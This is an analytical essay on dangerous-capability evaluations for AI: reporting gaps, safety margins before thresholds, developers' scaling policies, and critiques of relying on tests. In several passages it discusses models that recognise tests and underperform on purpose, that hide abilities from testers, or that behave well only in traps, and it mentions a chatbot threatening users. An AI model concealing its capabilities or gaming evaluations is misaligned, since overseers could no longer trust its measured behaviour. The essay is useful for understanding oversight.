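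*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and the reports were among the most detailed available, so the results are better evidence of normal practice than of compliance. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least in part. For eight, at least one report met it in full.

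None of the reports met the other seven. None described its elicitation in full, and none specified what finding would falsify its conclusion about the model's capabilities. This last omission is especially serious for an if-then commitment, because a developer that hasn't said in advance which result would change its mind can more easily call any result reassuring.

Reed and colleagues also found a test whose format may have hidden progress. OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests whether models can solve problems in laboratory protocols, and had its models pick one correct answer from several. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required models to identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may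 have reached its ceiling. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

In June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* introduced a tool for monitoring the documentation of AI tests in general. The tool covers 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks, and the paper still found systematic gaps in reporting.

Governments have also started to agree on methods. The UK, the US, the European Union and seven other members belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. Its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came out in July 2026. It tells evaluators to first define what they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks, use enough questions for statistically reliable results, and check automated graders against human judgement.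 It also tells them to record each change they make while searching for a model's best performance.

This covers a good part of the specification, but only for the simpler tests. The guide leaves out the design of new tests, the evaluation of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. A developer near a threshold is likely to need all four. The guide is also meant mainly to help outside evaluators support the adoption of AI, and it doesn't explain how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

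The members also have not agreed on whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how a measured ability could lead to real harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists this as an open question alongside eight areas of agreement. Unlike a general benchmark, a threshold test needs a risk model, because the theory is the reason for attaching safeguards to the score. After the guide came out, the network planned to work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

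### Objections to the call

Some evaluation researchers thought that Apollo was calling for something that already partly existed. The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) welcomed the overall message but said it would comment on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Since the 1950s, psychologists have written about whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. Burden wants AI evaluators to learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long tested intelligence in different species. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of evaluation researchers often work in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's contributions.

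Apollo's essay did credit earlier work on algorithmic auditing and suggested borrowing statistical practices from physics and other fields. Evaluators have since drawn on more of the older work. The NAAIMES guide uses the concept of construct validity from psychology, and *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes audits that treat the judges of AI output as measuring instruments, in the style of psychological testing.

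*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at AISI, compares tests for scheming by AI models with earlier attempts to teach apes language. Its recommendations, according to Mayne in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, include using control conditions, defining the concept carefully and not relying on anecdotes. Mayne considers these relatively uncontroversial and suspects that people disagree about how far they apply to existing work. Scheming tests concern what models tend to do, but the recommendations would suit capability tests too.

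Methods borrowed from older disciplines have limits, because a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. With language models, a test can also overestimate ability. A person who answers difficult questions about virology has usually spent time in a laboratory, so the answers are some evidence of practical skill. A model may have learned the answers from text alone, so evaluators have to establish separately whether it can help with practical work.

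Critics also say that evaluators build many tests without knowing what anyone should do about the results. A product launch, a public demonstration or an accident may also influence governments more than a test score does. If-then commitments do attach a consequence to the test, at least on paper. But the reports that Reed and colleagues examined suggest that developers often don't say which results would lead to which conclusions. The criticism is fair to that extent, and the remedy is to decide how the results will be used before designing the test.

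According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. If no result would change the next step, the evaluators can spend their time elsewhere. A commitment that takes effect only after an accident has failed in its purpose, even though accidents may well be more persuasive than scores.

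The worry that evaluation science will advance more slowly than the models is harder to answer. Apollo compared evaluation with aviation, which by its account went from pioneers trying to stay in the air in the early 1900s to statistically supported safety standards after about 1960. AI evaluators don't have that long. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) criticizes the field for continuing to produce fixed benchmarks that it expects to be much less useful within months. According to AISI, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own in its tests has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has become faster.

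The best reply to this worry is that evaluation methods stay useful longer than individual test questions. A statistical framework, a procedure for checking graders or a reporting checklist can be reused on the next model even when the old tasks have become too easy. Good forecasts would also help evaluators choose which tests to start building before they are needed. This saves time on every part of the work except gathering evidence that each new set of tasks tracks the danger, which is slow for biological weapons.

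Even a mature science of evaluations could be wrong. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that an established field can be missing something that only a later breakthrough reveals. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* begins with the view that evaluations alone cannot assure an AI system's safety, and calls for several layers of defence. Apollo also predicted in 2024 that companies and governments would make high-stakes decisions with whatever tests they had rather than wait for better ones. A developer that does this needs a way to allow for errors it can't yet measure.

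## The case for acting before the threshold is reached

A developer can allow for errors in its tests by acting early. If it is worried about models that can do a certain kind of task, it might apply its safeguards to any model that can do a version of that task half as long. The distance between this earlier trigger and the threshold is the safety margin. It lets the developer put the safeguards in place in time even if a test somewhat underestimates a model.

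A margin below the threshold would be useful even if tests were perfect. Suppose a test correctly places a model just below the threshold. The developer adds no safeguards and continues training, and a few weeks later it has a model above the threshold. If the safeguards take months to build, the developer must either pause or continue without them.

### What a margin has to cover

The margin has to be wide enough for everything that could take a model past the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Models improve between tests, and they go on improving while the developer builds the safeguards. Testers may have failed to bring out some of a model's ability, or someone may add to it later with better tools. The measurement itself is also uncertain. A simple formula adds these up. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any company's policy:

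M = r(I + L) + e + u

M is the margin, in doublings of some measure of capability. The other letters stand for:

- r: the rate of progress, in doublings per month
- I: the interval between tests, in months
- L: the lead time, meaning the number of months it takes to build the safeguards
- e: ability that the testers failed to elicit or that later techniques will add, in doublings
- u: uncertainty in the measurement, in doublings

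Suppose capability is measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the time a skilled person would need for them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the threshold is 64-hour tasks. The developer tests every 4 months and needs 8 months to build its safeguards, and e and u are half a doubling each. If task length doubles every 4 months, M is 12/4 + 1, or 4 doublings, so the trigger is 64 hours halved four times, or 4 hours. If task length doubles every 7 months, M is 12/7 + 1, or about 2.7 doublings, and the trigger is near 10 hours.

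In the worst version of the faster case, a model scores just under 4 hours, which doesn't trigger the commitment. The two errors have made the score too low, and the model's true ability is just under 8 hours. By the next test, the developer's best model can do tasks of almost 16 hours, and the result triggers the commitment. The developer finishes the safeguards eight months later, after two more doublings, just as its best model reaches 64 hours.

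| Time per doubling | Time to build safeguards | Margin (M) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 doublings | 4 hours |
| 7 months | 8 months | 2.7 doublings | about 10 hours |
| 4 months | none, because they are ready or the developer pauses | 2 doublings | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 24 months | 8 doublings | 15 minutes |

Most of the margin in this example comes from the passage of time. Perfect tests would remove e and u but raise the trigger only from 4 hours to 8. Having the safeguards ready in advance would raise it to 16, even with the imperfect tests.

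Lead time matters mainly for safeguards that are hard to build. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that a developer can adopt quick, cheap measures as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, so these don't need an if-then commitment. By contrast, Anthropic (2023) guessed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that adequately protecting the weights of its level 4 models from capable thieves would take new research and multiple years of planning. With a lead time of two years, the trigger in the example drops to 15-minute tasks, so the developer has to start work while its models are still far below the threshold.

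The formula also assumes a steady rate of progress. Suppose the developer sets its trigger near 10 hours because it expects a doubling every 7 months, but the doubling takes only 4 months. In the worst case, its best model passes the threshold about five months before the safeguards are ready.

In another respect the formula is cautious, because it assumes that both errors understate ability and that both are at their full size. If the errors are independent, the usual statistical method of combining them gives about 0.7 doublings instead of 1, which would move the trigger in the faster case from 4 hours to almost 5.

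### How much later techniques can add

The hardest term to estimate is e, because part of it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provided an early basis for estimating it. The paper reviews ways to improve a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, or having it produce many answers and choosing the best.

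These techniques help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues compared them by estimating how much more training computation would produce the same improvement without the technique. If a model with a new tool performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the computation, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

They searched published results for cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. One such case was Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than 20 times the training computation. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1 percent of its original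 training computation.

Most of the techniques improved the model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run. Some techniques also made the model much more expensive to use, in one case by a factor of about 200, but that matters little to someone who needs only a few answers. A group that could never afford to train a leading model might still be able to push one past a threshold.

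Putting these figures straight into the formula would be a mistake. Many of the gains are narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their technique does especially well, and a very large gain can mean that more training hardly helps on that benchmark. One estimate was 1.2 million, from a set that Davidson and colleagues thought included implausibly high values. They had little confidence in any single number, but thought the numbers together showed that cheap techniques could match a ten- or hundredfold increase in training.

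They couldn't say how far the gains add up. They suspected that combining several techniques for the same task brings diminishing returns, but few studies had reported results for techniques both separately and together. Larger models often benefited more than small ones, which would make e increase with model size.

Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so those gains have already been made. Now e includes only the gains that testers leave out and those that others discover later, which remain hard to measure. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tracked such improvements by elapsed time because it had no metric for them, and it described their future effects as very difficult to estimate. AISI more recently found that an agent's measured capability changes when testers let it use more computation, which suggests that a test can still leave out a good deal.

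Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers could leave a safety margin by triggering safeguards below the capability level that concerns them. Developers might need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use the model and can stop a risky modification. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this, so it would need a wider margin.

### The margins that developers chose

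In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x. A model that only just triggered a warning in testing would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried the company. Anthropic promised to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

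A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could use up much of this buffer by growing almost fourfold before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could continue while evaluators ran the tests. It added no room for building safeguards, because it promised to pause training if they weren't ready and to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause.

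A factor of 1.5 also leaves little room for later techniques if a typical one is worth 5x. Anthropic's definition of a level 3 model partly addressed this by counting anything the model could do after additional work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. That would cover many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, and the tests every three months were supposed to catch new ones. Both provisions depended on Anthropic knowing about a technique and using it.

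The policy also covered what would happen if the buffer failed. If a model passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If it found it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering that model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, with the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw a model altogether.

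Anthropic disclosed in an October 2024 review of the policy's first year that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It couldn't make "confident buffer predictions" with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions.

Some of Anthropic's tests had also omitted basic elicitation methods, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that on many benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning alone was worth more than a 9x increase in training compute, which exceeds the whole buffer. They got much lower figures for another family of models, and Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The omission is still surprising, because the policy's buffer depended on good elicitation.

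Anthropic responded by tracking such omissions systematically. Separately, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it lengthened the regular interval between tests from three months to six so that its testers would not have to rush. By the formula, if capability doubles every 4 months, the three extra months use up another 0.75 doublings of margin. The change is worthwhile only if the extra time lets testers find at least that much hidden ability. Anthropic probably lost less margin than this, because it kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute would lead to new tests.

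Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, no longer had a numerical buffer. Anthropic instead had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold and unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. The margin had to allow for someone stealing the model, or modifying it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. The company would also informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round. If a model was just below the threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

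If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had reached it, as it did with a new model later that month. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave the safeguards off. But the width of the margin became a matter of judgement. The chief executive and the official in charge decided whether the evidence was good enough, and outsiders could no longer compare their decision with a published number.

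In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold. In the second version, from February 2025, it said that these evaluations would have a specific "alert threshold", separate from the critical capability level.

The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but the code doesn't set its size. It must account for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and the possibility that safeguards fail or that people get around them. The formula leaves out this last possibility because it assumes that safeguards work once they are ready. As quoted by METR, the code also requires at least one of a developer's risk tiers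 to be one the model hasn't reached, so the developer must always define a further threshold before its model gets there.

Anthropic's 6x buffer is gone, and the company rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. The 2025 version included its margin in a chapter on capability assessment, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no such chapter. The main chapters of Version 3.4 cover recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and reports on risk.

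With the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would continue to apply safeguards before models reached critical capability levels. In April 2026, it added lower "tracked capability levels" in certain areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers these levels an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

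### The dispute over the "yellow line"

A safety margin works only if everyone knows which level is the warning and which is the threshold. Anthropic's first policy left this unclear for models that can act on their own.

The policy listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert between 2 and 8 hours. In one, the model had to add a feature to an open-source program. In another, it had to build a simple program that would spread to computers with almost no defenses. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the evaluation threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

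In the main text, Anthropic defined a level 3 model as one with a 50 percent success rate on these tasks. In the appendix, it called the tests "warning sign" evaluations and said it had chosen 50 percent as a conservative figure to implement the safety buffer. So a model that scored 50 percent had reached the threshold according to the main text, but was still about 6x below it according to the appendix. A few months later, Davidson and colleagues treated the figure as an example of a buffer.

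The difference became controversial in 2024, when Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models described the same score as a "yellow line". An outside critic accused the company of turning a threshold into a warning without amending its policy. The critic took this to imply that Anthropic wouldn't necessarily respond as promised if a model reached the line. The old line might well have been too low, but if so, the company should have raised it officially.

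An Anthropic employee replied that "yellow line" was just the company's term for a threshold expressed as a test score. Another reader concluded from the policy that the real threshold was a 50 percent success rate on tasks of this general kind, and that the five tasks were only examples. On that reading, Anthropic had not changed its policy, but it had chosen a bad warning. Five tasks from the same pool, with the same pass mark, are a small and noisy test of the threshold itself, so they don't provide a warning before it is reached.

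The critic withdrew the accusation in October 2024, conceding that the policy had been ambiguous. At the same time, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy was also unclear about whether the company could replace the sample tasks without updating the policy. It had replaced them with tasks it believed made the assessment stronger. No model had reached the threshold, so the disagreement never affected a decision.

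The complaint about the small test is the more lasting one. Suppose one model would pass 60 percent of all tasks of this kind, which puts it above the threshold, and another only 20 percent. The table shows how often a test of five randomly chosen tasks would misclassify each model.

| Passes needed to set off the alarm | Chance of missing the 60% model | Chance of flagging the 20% model |
|---|---|---|
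| 3 of 5 | 32% | 6% |
| 2 of 5 | 9% | 26% |
| 1 of 5 | 1% | 67% |

With a pass mark of three tasks, the test misses the more capable model almost a third of the time. A pass mark of two would have worked as a warning, but with more false alarms.

Anthropic built in some caution by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass such a task about 65 percent of the time. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise a 10 percent success rate easily. But that reasoning doesn't establish that the rule provided a safety margin of 6x in effective compute, or of any other particular size.

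### Converting compute into capability

Anthropic expressed its margin in effective compute, but its thresholds describe what a model can do. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of how quickly the dangerous ability grows with compute.

In the example with a threshold of 64-hour tasks, a 6x buffer in effective compute puts the trigger at about 26 hours if task length grows with the square root of effective compute, and below 2 hours if it grows with the square. If the ability appears suddenly at some scale, there is no fixed conversion between effective compute and task length. Anthropic thought in 2024 that this presented minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but it expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

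To find the right conversion, a developer would have to test models of different sizes and see how their scores change, using the same tests whose errors the margin is supposed to cover. It can estimate those errors to some extent, since repeated testing can show how noisy a score is, and a slower, more realistic test can sometimes show how far off a quick one was. Without such an estimate, a developer that sets a margin of "6x" can't know how much protection it provides.

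A developer can act before a model reaches the threshold by choosing an easier task as the trigger. Anthropic did this for AI research in its 2025 policy. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the earlier checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, its level 3 security standard. It would then also start testing for the full threshold. A model that can't do the checkpoint tasks presumably can't replace a researcher, so failing them can rule out the threshold. The time between reaching the checkpoint and reaching the threshold is still a guess.

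Karnofsky suggests tying the decision to the hardest test that evaluators could run within a year or so, which he calls a "limit eval". For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed could still lack the dangerous ability, since success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success outside it. But evaluators would have no practical way left to check, so he thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

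This trigger comes much later than one set with a 6x buffer. It spares the developer from protecting against models that only do well on easy questions, but it leaves little time to build safeguards. It therefore suits a developer that already has them or is willing to pause.

### The price of a wide margin

A developer that is unsure about all these quantities could choose a very wide margin. The trigger would then apply to many models that are years away from being dangerous, or that would never become dangerous. As the margin grows, the policy becomes more like one that puts strong safeguards on every model, and it loses the main advantage of an if-then commitment.

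Anthropic's 2023 policy had a procedure for false alarms. If an alarm went off before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and analyse the risk. If it concluded that the test had been too conservative and the model was not close to the next level, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue. Some such procedure is necessary, because a badly chosen test could otherwise halt training of a harmless model indefinitely. But the procedure also gives a company under commercial pressure a way to explain away a real warning. Requiring a formal policy update at least makes the change visible, and Anthropic's board had to approve it.

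False alarms do less harm if the early trigger requires only preparation. A developer can set a low trigger for starting to build safeguards and running more demanding tests, and a higher one for having the safeguards in place. If the early alarm is false, the developer has spent money on safeguards it will probably need for a later model, and customers have lost nothing. The higher trigger still needs a margin for e and u, and for progress until the next test, but it no longer has to cover the whole time needed to build the safeguards.

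No margin will help if the score has little to do with the danger. A lower trigger also would not reliably catch a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose, because the model could fail the easier tasks too. Anthropic warned in its first policy that a misaligned level 4 model might know enough about its situation to conceal its abilities from some tests.

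## The case against resting safety decisions on capability tests

Even with better tests and wider margins, the developer still infers from a failed test that a model isn't dangerous. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised this reasoning in two papers in late 2024, *Declare and Justify* and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that it has limits which more thorough testing can't remove, as long as testers judge capability from a model's behaviour.

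### Who the testers have to beat

Each task a model completes sets a lower bound on its capability, which is partly why Barnett and Thiergart think tests are worth running. People can also use the results to anticipate which jobs AI may soon automate, and opponents in a policy debate can use them as shared facts. But the lower bound applies mainly to the tasks in the test. A model that correctly answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, though its score is weak evidence of how well it would do in a real attack.

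A model's failure on a capability test doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of it. New software around GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, raised its success rate at exploiting one type of software flaw from 5 percent to 71 percent. If the worry is misuse, though, testers only need to know what people could get the model to do, which means they have to be better than any potential attacker at finding dangerous uses.

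Testers need to find any method that an attacker might find, which is harder than outperforming a typical attacker. Suppose that 100 groups independently try to misuse a model that passed as safe, and that each has a 2 percent chance of finding a method the testers missed. The chance that at least one group succeeds is about 87 percent.

Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet the condition in principle if they had advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training and the freedom to fine-tune it. These testers could probably outdo amateurs but might not outdo a government's specialists, and they can't easily find out because the specialists' skills are classified. Such specialists may not bother with a model less skilled than they are unless it makes attacks much cheaper or allows new ones. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that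 the tests of 2024 overlooked important threats or failed to bring out what models could do.

The testers also lose their advantage if the developer publishes the weights or attackers steal them. The risk of theft makes an if-then commitment partly circular. The commitment may require strong protection of the weights only after a test finds a dangerous capability, but a test that finds none is trustworthy only if the weights are already well protected.

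Models that act on their own are a harder case, because a model may be better at using its abilities than testers are at finding them. It might also fail a test on purpose. Testers can sometimes reveal a hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on good answers, but they need good answers to train on, and nobody can supply examples of a type of software flaw that no human has discovered. Testers can also set traps in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved. Harmful behaviour in a trap reveals a problem, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the trap. And a powerful misaligned model might do damage during training or while the company uses it internally, before anyone tests the finished version.

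A safety margin depends on warning signs that appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous ability may follow its warning sign too quickly for a scheduled test to fall between them, or that one underlying improvement may produce both at once. The margin in the previous section's example came from a known rate of progress, and they deny that developers can know that rate for a dangerous ability. However, their argument is about what developers can't guarantee. They don't document a case in which a dangerous capability arrived without warning, so the argument gives little idea of how often margins would fail.

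### Declare, justify or halt

If a failed test proves so little, a safety commitment needs a rule for cases where nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. An ordinary if-then commitment lets the developer continue until a test finds danger. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose putting the burden of proof on the developer. Anyone who uses a test to argue that a model is safe would have to publicly list and justify the assumptions behind the argument, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were missing or inadequate.

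The paper lists three assumptions behind a test of an existing model. A forecast about future models rests on its own versions of these three, plus four more. The table combines the two lists.

| What the developer assumes | Whether it could justify this, according to Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| It has considered every route to serious harm | Perhaps for misuse, with expert help; much harder for autonomous models, which may notice routes that people don't |
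| A model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the dangerous ones | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous models |
| The testers brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have better access than attackers; unclear how for autonomous models |
| Warning signs must appear before the danger does | Not rigorously at present |
| The gap between warning and danger is wide enough to catch | No, because nobody can predict its size |
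| The developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if people who understand these factors report them honestly |
| Its forecasts are accurate | Not yet, because forecasters have no track record |

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would do much more than require disclosure, though they present it as a practical way to make development more transparent. They want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. A regulator who applied this strictly in 2024 would have halted any developer whose work counted as high-risk. The regulator would also have needed a way to decide which systems were high-risk, and would probably have used computation or a capability test.

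Anthropic's 2025 policy also required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, but Anthropic's own executives judged the evidence. The outside review is therefore as important to the proposal as the burden of proof.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more recent scheme, in which the standard of proof depends on the stakes. Providers would submit a "Validity Case" with evidence of what their system can do and its known limitations, and organisations that use the system would have to justify using it in their own setting. The assessor would decide how much evidence to demand based on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. This avoids halting everything that nobody fully understands, but for an irreversible catastrophe it presumably leads back to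 a demanding standard.

### The comparison with other dangerous industries

Simeon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, had already argued for putting the burden of proof on developers. He drew on the safety standards of other industries, especially nuclear power. Organisations in these industries first state how much risk they will accept, in both likelihood and severity. They then look systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate each risk, reduce those that are too high, and report to the people exposed. They have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and saying "we don't know" counts as a failure.

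Campos complained that scaling policies skip the beginning of this process. They list capabilities to test for but don't specify how much risk those capabilities represent. METR had suggested a threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could use a model to develop bioweapons about as well as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of them could, a question nobody can answer without a stated limit on risk.

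Anthropic's first policy described a level 3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world by copying itself. Campos pointed out that this could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommends that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

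Campos disagreed with the view that whoever claims AI is dangerous bears the burden of proof because no catastrophe has happened. He said there were already signs of trouble. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and developers couldn't stop people from getting around their models' refusals. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had shown damage on earlier flights. Feynman argued that surviving a malfunction nobody fully understands doesn't guarantee surviving the next one.

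Campos would keep capability tests for monitoring risks that a developer has already identified. An independent body would choose forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to make the main assessment. They would estimate, for example, the annual chance that a particular government steals a level 3 model, or that a catastrophe happens before the tests for level 4 raise an alarm.

This would be politically uncomfortable, because a company would have to publish how much harm it is willing to risk. One of Campos's sample limits is a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. With a population of 8 billion, a model at that limit would have an expected death toll of at least 80,000. But a company that publishes no number may be accepting a similar or larger risk.

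The bigger problem is that the estimates would be hard to check. When Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew, some put the annual chance that a level 3 system causes human extinction above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. A year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of who was right. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had to estimate the risk of rare accidents with little data, but they at least understood how a reactor works and how it can fail. Campos himself says this is a large part of why nuclear risks are now easier to bound.

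To estimate the risk from an AI model, the panel would have to know what the model can do, and much of that information would come from capability tests. Ordinary risk management would therefore still depend on tests. It would change what happens when the tests are inconclusive, since the company would then have failed to show that the risk was acceptable.

### What both sides concede

The critics' central premise is largely undisputed. Karnofsky wrote in September 2024 that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. He described the work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready to contain them.

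He reached a different conclusion because he was looking for a framework that could reduce risk without slowing harmless technology, which means accepting some doubt.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that they "do not have an adequate answer" to what should replace reliance on evaluations. Their interim recommendations include much stronger cybersecurity, monitoring for signs of misalignment, and research that might eventually support real guarantees. Independent auditors would get the same access to models as the developers, including versions without safeguards. They would test a model first, let the developer do its own tests, then review the developer's work and test again.

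They also recommend "conservative red lines", at which a capability evaluation would trigger a halt. They would still use a test to decide when to stop, but would set the line much lower than a reliable test would require. To resume after a halt, the developer would need a more principled case for safety than a quick fix or the argument that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify stopping. The drawback is that false alarms would be common and hard to overturn, so some harmless models would stay on hold for a long time.

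In practice, both sides would act on a positive result, but they disagree about a negative one. Karnofsky would let the developer continue without the expensive safeguards, while Barnett and Thiergart don't think the result justifies that unless the developer can defend the assumptions behind it.

### Is a margin an engineering answer?

In online discussion of Anthropic's first policy, one participant thought that companies testing for signs of a dangerous capability should be able to notice them before the capability appeared. A critic asked how likely that was. The policy's defender answered that companies could make it almost as likely as they wanted by using more sensitive tests and building in safety buffers. On this view, missed warnings are an engineering problem, and the policy's core assumption is sound.

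The critic thought buffers helped, but that a company with level 2 precautions would still train a level 3 model at some point. The critic doubted that the right decision would be obvious if the company's researchers saw a 10 percent chance that the next fourfold increase in scale would produce such a model. If the company went ahead at 10 percent every time, and the chances were independent, it would more likely than not reach level 3 within seven increases.

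The defender is right about dangers that grow out of easier abilities, because testers can detect those abilities early if they accept more false alarms. The defender's argument is much weaker when a model hides its abilities or becomes dangerous in a way nobody considered.

### Was a stronger policy available?

In another reply, a comment under Campos's essay, a defender of scaling policies accepted much of the criticism but denied that anything better was available. The defender agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but said this wasn't the real disagreement. The defender expected that putting such policies into law would make stronger regulation easier later, as AI's growing economic impact kept creating opportunities to legislate. Campos thought there was too little time to rely on later revisions, and he expected companies to lobby for a weak version that policymakers couldn't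 tell from a strong one.

Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even preliminary policies reduce risk, because they make protective measures urgent and make a pause more likely if those measures aren't ready. He didn't consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky gave a similar account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), where he wrote that one of his original goals was to create "forcing functions", so that a company would work hard on safeguards because falling short of its own policy would be embarrassing.

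A company that starts building safeguards two years early, because it expects a future model to need them, gains something even if the eventual test misses the danger. This is an important reply to the argument about bad tests, but it holds only if the company believes the test will probably raise an alarm. If the company expects to pass easily or to rewrite the policy, little forces it to prepare.

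Karnofsky's post accompanying Anthropic's rewritten policy started a dispute about whether the whole effort had been misdirected. One critic argued that, some three years earlier, people worried about AI could have pressed governments to slow it down directly, for instance by limiting the computation used in training. Instead, the critic said, most of the resources went into conditional commitments, with METR and Apollo Research building the tests and others negotiating the consequences. The critic concluded that the plan had produced neither clear tests nor real commitments and had been a huge waste.

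A defender agreed that political will had fallen well short of what supporters of the commitments expected, and that some of their founding hopes now looked untenable. The defender thought this counted even more against campaigns for an immediate pause, and argued that a global pause in 2023 would also have sacrificed useful safety research while barely reducing catastrophic risk. The critic answered that the real alternative had always been to tell policymakers plainly about the risk of extinction and to pursue a range of measures, such as liability for harm, taxes on chips and moratoriums on data centres, rather than a sudden pause.

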